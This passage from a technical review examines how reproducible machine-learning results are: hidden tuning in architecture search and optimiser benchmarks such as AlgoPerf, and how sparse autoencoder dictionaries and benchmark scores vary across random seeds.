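| DARTS, a leading search method | 55.7 | 55.9 (new search) |
| ENAS, another leading method | 56.3 | 58.6 (same layout, retrained) |
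| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | none |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 56.5 (new seeds) |

Random search with early stopping almost matched the published ENAS result and clearly beat the attempt to reproduce it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its error rate was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS was still better on the Penn Treebank, but by much less than originally reported. The original random search had tried eight layouts and reached a perplexity of 59.4, 3.7 points behind DARTS. Early stopping let Li and Talwalkar try more than 300 layouts in the same two GPU-days, which reduced the gap to 0.7.

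The last method in the table trains one set of weights that all layouts share, so the script doesn't train each one separately. New seeds alone moved its result by a point, from the best in the table to slightly worse than random search with early stopping. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned this method by hand, using a stricter limit on the size of updates, smaller batches and a larger network. In intermediate tests, these changes improved the average perplexity from 65.9 to 64.7, but a rerun of the tuned version gave 65.4, so luck may account for more than half of the gain.

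They also checked 12 papers on architecture search that had appeared at three major conferences since 2018. None was exactly reproducible. Six teams had released their search code and seven had released the code for evaluating the resulting network, but none had released the random seeds. Two teams had tuned their final networks without documenting how. For DARTS on CIFAR-10, releasing the seeds would not have been enough, because the code could give different results with the same seed. All 12 papers described automatic methods, so automation had not guaranteed reproducibility.

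### Fourteen practices and a few shared benchmarks

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, responded to such problems with a checklist:

| Area | Practices |
|---|---|
| Releasing code | 1. Release the training code. 2. Release the search code. 3. Don't wait until the code is tidy. |
| Comparing methods | 4. Use the same benchmark, not just the same dataset. 5. Test each component separately. 6. Evaluate all methods in the same way. 7. Report performance at different amounts of computing. 8. Compare with random choice and random search. 9. Use several seeds. 10. Use precomputed benchmarks where possible. 11. Control for hardware, running time and software versions. |
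| Reporting | 12. Report how you tuned the search method itself. 13. Report the computing used by the whole procedure. 14. Report every detail of the set-up. |

Training code comes first because it often matters more than the architecture. Lindauer and Hutter cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which better training techniques and a larger network together added 3% to accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1%. If two papers use different training recipes, the difference in their final scores may be mostly due to the recipes.

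Practice 12 deals with hidden tuning. A search method has hyperparameters of its own, and for DARTS they can make the difference between excellent networks and useless ones. Lindauer and Hutter had repeatedly heard people say that of course a method needs tuning before it works on a new dataset. They object that this "just replaces manual architecture engineering" with manual tuning of the search, and want the tuning time to count as part of the method's running time. Practice 13 applies the same principle to repeated searches. If a team runs k searches, validates each result and then trains the winner, the full cost is

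k · (search time + validation time) + final training time

Four searches of one day each, half a day of validation for each result and three days of final training add up to nine days. A paper that counted only the successful search would report one day.

Shared benchmarks have since made several of these practices easier to follow. NAS-Bench-101 provides results for every architecture in a set of 423,000, all trained with one recipe, so a new search method can look up an architecture's score instead of training it. The 2020 revision of Lindauer and Hutter's paper lists five such tables, plus NAS-Bench-301, which predicts scores for about 10¹⁸ architectures from a sample of 60,000. Researchers without GPUs can now repeat a search hundreds of times with different seeds. Weight-sharing methods benefit less because they still have to train during the search.

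Precomputed tables make comparisons between search methods cleaner, but they don't show whether one training recipe suits all layouts equally well. Many benchmarks are also easy. Lindauer and Hutter note that random search often comes within 0.5% of the best possible result, which makes it hard to tell good methods from mediocre ones. After more than 300 papers, most evaluations still used CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, and researchers may well have fitted their methods to those two datasets.

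### How the search range picks the winner

Even a fully documented search can mislead, because somebody has to decide where to search. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, give two examples. In one, they trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, on the Wikitext-2 dataset with two kinds of momentum. Momentum makes each update depend partly on earlier ones, so that training keeps moving in a consistent direction. Heavy ball is the plain version, and Nesterov momentum evaluates the gradient slightly further ahead. They tuned only the learning rate, with two different grids and ten repetitions each:

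| Learning rates tried | Better optimiser |
|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | Nesterov |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Heavy ball |

Both grids look sensible, and the finer one contains all four values of the coarser one. Unless chance differences between runs explain the reversal, Nesterov's best learning rate must be among the five that the coarse grid leaves out. If a paper used the coarse grid, anyone who reran its published code with the same seeds would find heavy ball ahead.

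Their other example concerns Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. In a well-known experiment from 2017, Wilson and colleagues found that Adam classified CIFAR-10 images less accurately than plain gradient descent and heavy ball. They had tuned Adam's learning rate but left its other settings at their defaults. Cooper and colleagues also tuned ε, a constant that normally just prevents division by zero, and the difference disappeared. The formula for Adam's update shows why:

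update = −α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If ε is far larger than √v, the update is approximately −(α/ε) · m, which is heavy ball with a learning rate of α/ε. Adam can therefore approximate heavy ball if the search includes very large values of ε, so it should do at least about as well.

Cooper and colleagues ran each setting five times. Their results, with error bars, supported the original conclusion under one hyperparameter search and contradicted it under the other. More seeds would only have made each conclusion look firmer. Comparisons between SAE variants carry the same risk.

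### A defended random search

To describe the problem precisely, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to deceive a researcher. The demon may choose any permitted search range and any seed, run as many searches as fit into a time budget t, and delete the ones that don't help. A procedure is safe from deception if, for every claim p,

not (the demon can make the researcher conclude p within t, and can also make the researcher conclude not-p within t)

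The demon stands for the worst case. Real researchers usually pick search ranges out of habit or by chance, but a procedure that withstands the demon's choices also withstands theirs.

One procedure that meets this condition is their defended random search:

1. The script draws K · R hyperparameter settings at random from a chosen distribution and trains with each.
2. It divides the results into R groups of K.
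3. It draws a conclusion from each group separately, in the usual way, for example by comparing the best runs.
4. It accepts a conclusion only if all R groups agree. Otherwise it concludes nothing.

The proof requires enough groups, and it requires that the permitted distributions resemble one another. No distribution may give any set of hyperparameter values more than e^γ times the probability that another permitted distribution gives it. The defence then holds if

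R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

Suppose each group has 10 runs and the demon can afford 10,000 runs. The cost of the defence depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Largest permitted ratio of probabilities | Groups needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 53 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 386 | 3,860 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4,694 | 46,940 |

An honest researcher needs about a twentieth of the demon's computing in the first case and almost five times as much as the demon in the last. The assumption also rules out the most common disagreement, which is over the range to search. If one researcher draws learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and another from 0.001 to 1, only the second can draw a rate of 0.5. The ratio of probabilities is then infinite, and no number of groups is enough. The guarantee covers only people who agree on the range and differ in how they spread their runs across it. The two Wikitext-2 grids would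 fall outside it for the same reason.

Requiring every group to agree also makes the procedure very cautious. If one method really is better and has an independent 95% chance of coming out ahead in each group, the chance that all 53 groups agree is only about 7% (0.95⁵³). The procedure would usually reach no conclusion.

In their experiment, Cooper and colleagues used a relaxed version of the rule, which the proof does not cover. They made 200 random runs for each of the three optimisers, drew 10,000 small samples of the results, took a majority vote within each sample, and accepted a conclusion if a large enough share of the samples supported it. Plain gradient descent was no better than Adam in 79% of the samples, and heavy ball was no better than Adam in 83%. They would accept both conclusions at a threshold of 75%, only the one about heavy ball at 80%, and neither at 90%. The choice of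 threshold is therefore a new researcher degree of freedom.

They had also chosen the range for ε after seeing where Adam did well, and they recommend widening a range until performance gets worse at its edges. This advice is easy to follow and would have exposed the problem with ε. It would not have helped with the Wikitext-2 grids, because the problem there was the spacing between values. Cooper and colleagues say that their defence only prevents contradictory conclusions and does not establish which optimiser is better.

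### AlgoPerf

Optimiser research offers a more direct test of hands-off training. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) describe a field with well over a hundred published methods and no agreement on which is best. The people who invent an optimiser usually also run the main comparison, so they control how well its rivals are tuned. Dahl and colleagues also argue that researchers can compare only specific instances of optimisers, not whole families. Adam, for example, may beat a rival under one tuning procedure and lose to it under another.

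AlgoPerf is a benchmark run by a working group of MLCommons, a machine learning consortium. The organisers fix the models, the data, the hardware and a target score for each task, such as a certain error rate in speech recognition. Entrants supply the training algorithm, and the benchmark measures how long the network takes to reach the target on validation data. Entrants may choose a batch size for each task to use the hardware's memory well, but no other setting may depend on the task.

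The benchmark has two tracks. In the external-tuning track, the organisers try several hyperparameter settings on each task and count only the fastest. In the self-tuning track, each entry gets one configuration for all tasks. The entry may adjust its own hyperparameters during training, but the time this takes counts towards its total.

The score rewards reliability as well as speed. For each multiple of the fastest time, the organisers calculate the share of tasks where an entry reached the target within that multiple. If it needed no more than 1.5 times the fastest time on four of nine tasks, its share at 1.5 is 4/9. They average these shares over a range of multiples, so an entry that was fastest on every task would score 1. An entry gets no credit for a task if it misses the target, even narrowly. Because every time is relative to the fastest, an entry's score can fall when somebody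 else submits a faster entry.

### The 2025 competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, which had eight main tasks. The organisers ran each self-tuning entry with five seeds per task and used the median time. To discourage entrants from tailoring their algorithms to the published tasks, they also tested entries on task variants drawn only after submissions closed.

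In the self-tuning track, only one of the five entries beat the organisers' baseline. This was Schedule-Free AdamW, which trained about 8% faster on average. (AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step.) The other entries show how differently people approached the problem:

- One entry ran three configurations of NAdamW, a variant with Nesterov momentum, one after another. It took about four times as long as the baseline to reach the target for predicting clicks on advertisements, and nearly three times as long for translation.
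- Two used learned optimisers, neural networks that someone had trained on small tasks to produce weight updates.
- AdamG, from research on "parameter-free" optimisation, reached no target at all.

The self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was therefore a fixed recipe with well-chosen constants. The entry that searched during training lost because the search took time. Under the external-tuning rules, Schedule-Free AdamW would have come eighth. Distributed Shampoo, which won that track, was about 24% faster on the seven tasks that both completed, but it had five machines' worth of tuning on each task. The external-tuning baseline had the same amount of tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW was still about 10% faster.

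Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that fully automatic training "remains a serious challenge". They also admit that the competition was in one respect easier than real use, because the organisers published a time budget and an achievable target for every task, whereas someone training a new network knows neither.

Making the tasks comparable took considerable work. Entrants could use either of two programming frameworks, JAX or PyTorch, which had different defaults for the starting weights, for a small constant in one kind of layer and for the formula of a common activation function. The organisers had to find and remove each difference. Such differences, like the changed defaults in SAELens, don't appear in a list of the settings a researcher chose.

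### Schedule-Free AdamW and the 2026 results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of the self-tuning track, with 13 submissions, nine tasks, newer hardware and tighter time budgets. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568 and reached the target on six of the nine tasks. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50, an image classifier.

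Most optimisers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so somebody has to decide in advance when training will end. Schedule-Free AdamW avoids this by keeping a running average of the weights, which has a similar steadying effect. It uses three versions of the weights:

- z, which the optimiser updates at each step
- x, a running average of z, which becomes the finished network
- y = (1 − β)x + βz, a point between them, where the optimiser computes the gradient

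This removes the decay schedule and the need to know the training length. The entrants still set the learning rate, β, a short warm-up and the strength of weight decay beforehand.

Having several versions of the weights also caused a bug. Some networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages they collect during training. The original entry collected these averages at y but evaluated the network at x, where they didn't match the activations. The updated entry runs the network an extra time at x on every third step to collect the right averages. With that change and others, ResNet-50 trained steadily instead of oscillating, though it still missed the target. The three-step interval is another constant that users of the code inherit.

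The JAX and PyTorch versions of the updated entry shared core hyperparameters but gave different results. The JAX version came fifth, reaching five targets. It reached the targets for language modelling and a second image classifier, which the PyTorch version missed, but missed those for translation and both speech recognition models, which the PyTorch version reached. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to differences in running time between the frameworks. A PyTorch step took well over twice as long as a JAX step on ResNet-50, but less than a fifth as long on one of the speech models.

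Another pair of entries used Muon, which rebalances the update to each weight matrix so that no single direction dominates. The PyTorch entry scored 0.423 and the JAX entry 0.285. To find out why, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Move from JAX to PyTorch | +0.012 |
| Divide the extra calculations among processors | +0.017 |
| Use the PyTorch entry's hyperparameters | +0.109 |

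Hyperparameters therefore account for almost four fifths of the gap between two entries with the same name. The order of the changes also matters. Dividing the calculations produced a gain of 0.017 with the old hyperparameters but 0.040 with the new ones, because good settings only help if the run finishes in time.

### Retention

A leaderboard shows how well one configuration did, but not how much better the same optimiser could have done with separate tuning for each task. Kasimbeg and colleagues measure this with retention. They drew 100 configurations for each of four optimisers and ran every configuration on all nine tasks. For configuration c on task w, the score is

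S(c, w) = time budget for w / time that c needs to reach the target

or zero if c needs more than twice the budget. For runs that ended before reaching the target, they estimated the time by extending the training curve. Then

retention = (best average score of any single configuration) / (average over tasks of the best score on each task)

For example, suppose configuration A scores 2 on one task and 0.5 on another, while B scores 0.5 and 2. Each averages 1.25. Choosing the better configuration for each task gives an average of 2, so retention is 1.25/2, or 62.5%.

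| Optimiser | One configuration | Tuned per task | Retention | Configurations averaging 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% | 1% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% | 85% |

Even the best of the four lost about a third of its potential performance when it had to use one configuration everywhere. Much of this loss comes from the learning rate. For NAdamW, the best 5% of learning rates for one speech recognition model hardly overlapped with the best 5% for the other, although both models were trained on the same recordings. A fixed recipe for SAEs may well have a similar problem across layers or variants, and nobody would notice it from the recipe's results alone.

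An optimiser with high retention can still perform poorly. Muon retained less than DiLoCo, but its single configuration did better (0.927 against 0.786), and per-task tuning improved Muon far more than DiLoCo. Muon would look like the clear winner in a paper that allowed tuning, but it falls slightly behind NAdamW under one shared configuration.

DiLoCo's figures also depend on the range of configurations the researchers tried. DiLoCo takes many ordinary AdamW steps and then applies momentum to their combined effect. The highest inner learning rate they tried was only 3.3 times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW's learning rate and 10,000 times for AdEMAMix's. They also fixed several of DiLoCo's other settings. A narrow range around values already known to be good will contain few failures and leave per-task tuning less room to help. The 1% failure rate therefore partly reflects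 earlier human tuning. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the gap between NAdamW and AdEMAMix.

Noise probably makes all four retention figures slightly too low. Per-task tuning takes the best of 100 scores on each task separately, which favours lucky runs, while luck partly averages out for a configuration that must do well on all nine tasks.

### The AdEMAMix entry that was really AdamW

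The second-place entry in 2026, listed as AdEMAMix, scored 0.519. This optimiser extends AdamW with a second, much slower running average of past gradients, so that gradients from much earlier in training still influence the updates. The slow average would be unhelpful at the start of training, so its weight in each update and how far back it reaches both increase gradually.

The entrants set the warm-up to 500,000 steps. The organisers' suggested training lengths ranged from about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so no run came close to finishing the warm-up. The weight rises linearly, so it had reached less than 2% of its final value when this entry hit its click-prediction target after 8,371 steps. On translation, the entry's longest successful run, the weight had reached 23% after 112,742 steps. The slow average had also barely begun to slow down, so it stayed close to the ordinary one. Adding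 a fraction of nearly the same average to an update mostly makes the update larger, much as a higher learning rate would.

Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW with a slightly different step size. It did reach six targets in the measured times, but a reader of the leaderboard would have credited the slow average, which had contributed little. The code was public and complete, but rerunning it would only have confirmed second place. Finding the problem required comparing one constant with the length of the runs.

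A second AdEMAMix entry did use the mechanism. Its warm-up lasted 60% of the suggested training length for each task, and its settings came from the best single configuration in the retention experiment. That experiment used the same nine tasks as the leaderboard, which should have given the entry an advantage. It still came twelfth of 13, with a score of 0.246, and met three targets. On language modelling it needed only 27% of the time budget, against 38% for the entry that behaved like AdamW. It was also faster on molecular property prediction, but it missed the targets for click prediction, translation and speech recognition.

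These results don't show that the slow average is useless. When Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored all entries with targets that were 10% easier, the working AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth to second, while the one that behaved like AdamW fell from second to seventh. The working version had evidently narrowly missed several of the original targets. The easier targets are not a neutral test either, because a 10% change matters much more on some tasks than on others. The baseline reached the easier click-prediction target in about 5% of its usual time, but needed about 75% for language modelling.

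The case is a clear example of hidden tuning, because a constant that looked like a technical detail determined which algorithm ran. Adaptive rules for SAEs have similar constants, such as the maximum change per batch in an L0 controller. As with the ghost-gradients bug in Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, a good overall result hid a component that wasn't working. Switching the component off and rerunning the script would have revealed the fault, and a hands-off pipeline makes this test easy.

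### No agreed target for dictionaries

AlgoPerf can rank training algorithms because researchers agree on its measure of success. If two speech recognition networks reach the same error rate, differences in how they work internally don't affect the benchmark result. Researchers train SAEs, however, to study the latents they learn. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error may contain different latents and lead researchers to different conclusions about the model.

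Nobody knows the correct dictionary for a real language model, so a competition to train SAEs fastest would need a substitute target. Reconstruction error at a fixed L0 is the obvious candidate, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in a toy model that it can favour the wrong features when L0 is too low. Other scores don't resolve this, because the SAEBench metrics rank the same SAE variants differently. AlgoPerf's organisers could base their targets on what well-tuned networks had achieved, but a target taken from a well-tuned SAE would carry over any errors in that SAE.

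Researchers can at least measure how much of a chosen score an SAE recipe loses when they use it across layers and models without local tuning. They could do this by calculating retention, which requires only a score and several tasks.

The comparison works better for probes, which have labels and held-out test data. A benchmark could run each probe recipe with a single configuration on all 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues and rank the recipes by test AUC. This would fairly test how well the recipes detect labelled concepts, but it would not show that the model had learned those concepts, because probes on random networks can also score well.

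SAEs trained on artificial data come closest to AlgoPerf's conditions, since the true features are known and an F1 score can serve as a target. But the settings that work best on artificial data may need retuning for a real model, where there are no known features to guide the tuning. The JumpReLU bandwidth, for example, depends on the scale of the activations.

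## How far repeated automated runs agree

A hands-off pipeline can fix every human decision in advance, but each run still needs a seed, and for SAEs the seed changes much of the result. Two SAEs trained with the same script and data but different seeds can share fewer than half of their latents. Benchmark scores for a trained SAE also change when researchers rerun the benchmark, though some change very little.

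### Two seeds, two dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each SAE in the main pair had 32,768 latents and was trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

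To find counterparts, a script has to match the latents, because a dictionary has no natural order. Latent 17 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,455 in the other. Paulo and Belrose did this in four steps:

1. They computed the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to pair the latents one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible.
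3. They repeated the matching with the encoder weights.
4. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

The encoder check is useful because looking only at the decoder can be misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a latent that almost never activates, because TopK keeps selecting other latents.

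Any cut-off also makes individual verdicts sensitive to small changes. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on artificial data with three seeds. Whether a feature counted as recovered depended on the seed for 55% of the true features, but the average similarity between the features and their closest latents changed by at most 0.0054.

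Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would have had no match (0.58⁸). So latents must differ greatly in how often they reappear, from nearly every run to hardly any.

Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. An unmatched latent can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher using only the other seed might never have found the citation latent.

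An SAE's loss has many local minima, unlike that of a penalised linear probe, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to these minima. In the conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add that the jumps in the TopK function may increase the disagreement.

### Agreement by chance

An average similarity is hard to interpret without knowing the average for unrelated dictionaries. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles, but each latent is compared with thousands of others and only the best match counts. Among 32,768 random directions, the best match has a similarity of about 0.15 if activations have 768 dimensions, and about 0.36 if they have 128. An average of 0.36 would therefore be well above chance for the wider model but no better than chance for the narrower one. Paulo and Belrose's percentages need no correction for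 chance, because their 0.7 cut-off is far above it.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu used a baseline of this kind to track SAEs during training. On a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on an algorithmic task with numbers modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction stopped improving within about 20 epochs (passes through the data). At that point, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance.

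These numbers imply a chance level of about 0.30, so perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for identical dictionaries, 0.73 becomes about 0.61. Liu also reports 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for one layer of Pythia-410M. That model has wider activations, which lower the chance level and allow much higher ratios, so these ratios don't mean that its SAEs agreed twice as well.

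*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same pattern when compute is limited. Decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance even though reconstruction appeared to have converged. With longer training, the decoders became more alike, but agreement in when latents activated and what they did lagged behind.

An early stopping or plateau rule that monitors only reconstruction loss may stop training or cut the learning rate while the dictionary still depends almost entirely on the seed.

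Agreement can also be spurious. Liu found that resampling dead latents raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of runs without resampling. Shared starting weights have a more lasting effect. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines archetypal SAEs, a design meant to make dictionaries more stable. In the usual set-up, both runs start from identical dictionaries, so they agree perfectly before training begins. In the paper's experiments with random starts, archetypal SAEs converged towards each other at about half the rate of ordinary TopK SAEs.

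Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope, their public collection for the Gemma 2 models, with the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think that group's positive results probably depend on the shared seed. A fixed seed makes reruns convenient, but they can't show whether a latent would reappear with a different seed.

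### The amount of training data

Training on more data makes SAE dictionaries more alike, even when most scores have little room to improve. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's matching method to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

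| Tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and several other scores rose and fell without a clear trend. For one ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, the automated explanation score was 0.703 at 5 million tokens and 0.712 at 500 million. A researcher who chose the training length by such scores could use 90% less data and get latents that mostly differ from those of the full run.

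The percentages are harder to interpret because the runs probably began from the same starting weights. In two of the paper's three examples of matched latents, the pair has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be extremely unlikely with independent starting weights. If so, some of the agreement existed before training, and SAEs with different seeds would agree less.

The training description is also inconsistent. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. That would take about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, the table shows the combined effect of less data and shorter training.

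### Which SAEs agree best

The largest experiment on seeds is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

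In the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs, far more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. The two experiments used different models, sites within the model and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoders to match.

They also compared SAE variants. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

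| Variant | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

L1 SAEs were the most reproducible but had the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose had also found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

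*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared seven SAE variants on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs agreed most closely across repeated runs, with an average matched similarity of about 0.80 for TopK. L1 SAEs agreed less, partly because many of their latents were rarely active and matched poorly.

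The results probably conflict partly because Song and colleagues ran a hyperparameter sweep for each variant and kept the configuration with the highest agreement between runs. Their result is evidence that TopK SAEs can be quite consistent, but it doesn't show how consistent they are when the settings are chosen for another purpose. The measures also differ, and an average similarity of 0.80 is possible even when many latents fall below a cut-off of 0.7.

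Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. The theorem guarantees uniqueness given k · C(n, k)² suitable examples, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Their toy experiment, with 16 latents and k = 3, would require 940,800 examples. They generated 50,000, and the TopK SAE still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, so uniqueness may need far fewer examples than the theorem requires. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, even k = 2 would require about 36 quadrillion. The researchers accept that they can't verify this condition on a real model.

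Latents that fire rarely or match poorly between runs deserve less trust. In one pair of TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent. A language model also rated how alike the explanations of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for the least similar pairs and 8.3 for the most similar.

### Could different dictionaries be equally good?

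Disagreement between seeds would matter less if every dictionary described the same activations equally well. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view and suggest treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how this could happen when all activations lie along one direction, v. Suppose SAE A has two latents that each point 80° away from v, one tilted north and the other south. If both are equally active, their sideways parts cancel and the sum lies exactly along v. SAE B does the same with latents tilted east and west. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the cosine similarity between a latent in A and one in B is only cos²(80°), or 0.03.

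Training a TopK SAE with k of 2 or more does not favor a single latent along v over either dictionary. An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because reconstructing an activation of size 1 takes a total latent activation of 1 with the single latent and 5.8 with the tilted pair. This may help explain why L1 SAEs agreed better in two of the three studies.

The best evidence from a real model comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. They removed randomly chosen stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable latents also tended to detect superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

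As a group, the unstable latents in one run pointed into roughly the same region of activation space as those in another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs end up with different axes for the same space. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

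This supports the idea of equally good dictionaries, though the size of the shared region weakens the evidence. The region's measured effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two runs can share a region that large and still have little in common. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

*PhysSAE* (2026) makes a similar argument for networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds had an average matched similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how the network localises causal effects was stable across seeds of the physics network. Because the two comparisons varied different seeds, a more direct test would keep the network fixed and recompute the measure with each SAE.

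Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence of equal quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose latent directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. If partly random SAEs score this well, two trained SAEs with equal scores could both be poor.

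Agreement between seeds measures something these scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable across seeds, although automated explanations could still score highly. A researcher who only needs a good reconstruction can probably use any seed, but a claim that a model has a particular latent may hold for only one run.

### Rescoring the same SAE

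Evaluation scores can vary between runs on the same SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six SAEBench evaluations five times each on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's seed.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
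| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing and sae-probes test how well a probe can detect a concept from very few latents. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. SCR removes latents linked to a misleading cue and checks whether a biased probe improves. TPP removes the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse.

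The last column applies to two SAEs scored once each. If s is the standard deviation, then

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 · s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.776 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs may well be noise on one-latent sparse probing, but on sae-probes it would be five times the threshold.

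The sae-probes version is steadier partly because it uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original uses five. If each dataset contributed similar, independent noise, the larger number would cut the noise by a factor of about 4.8, but the thresholds differ by a factor of almost nine. The rest of the difference may come from the probes' regularisation, which sae-probes sets by cross-validation.

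Averaging several evaluations also lowers the threshold, though by less than Chanin states. Chanin gives a threshold of about 1.6 · s for three evaluations of each SAE, but the paper's formula gives 2.27 · s. For one-latent sparse probing, this correction raises the threshold from 0.014 to 0.020.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

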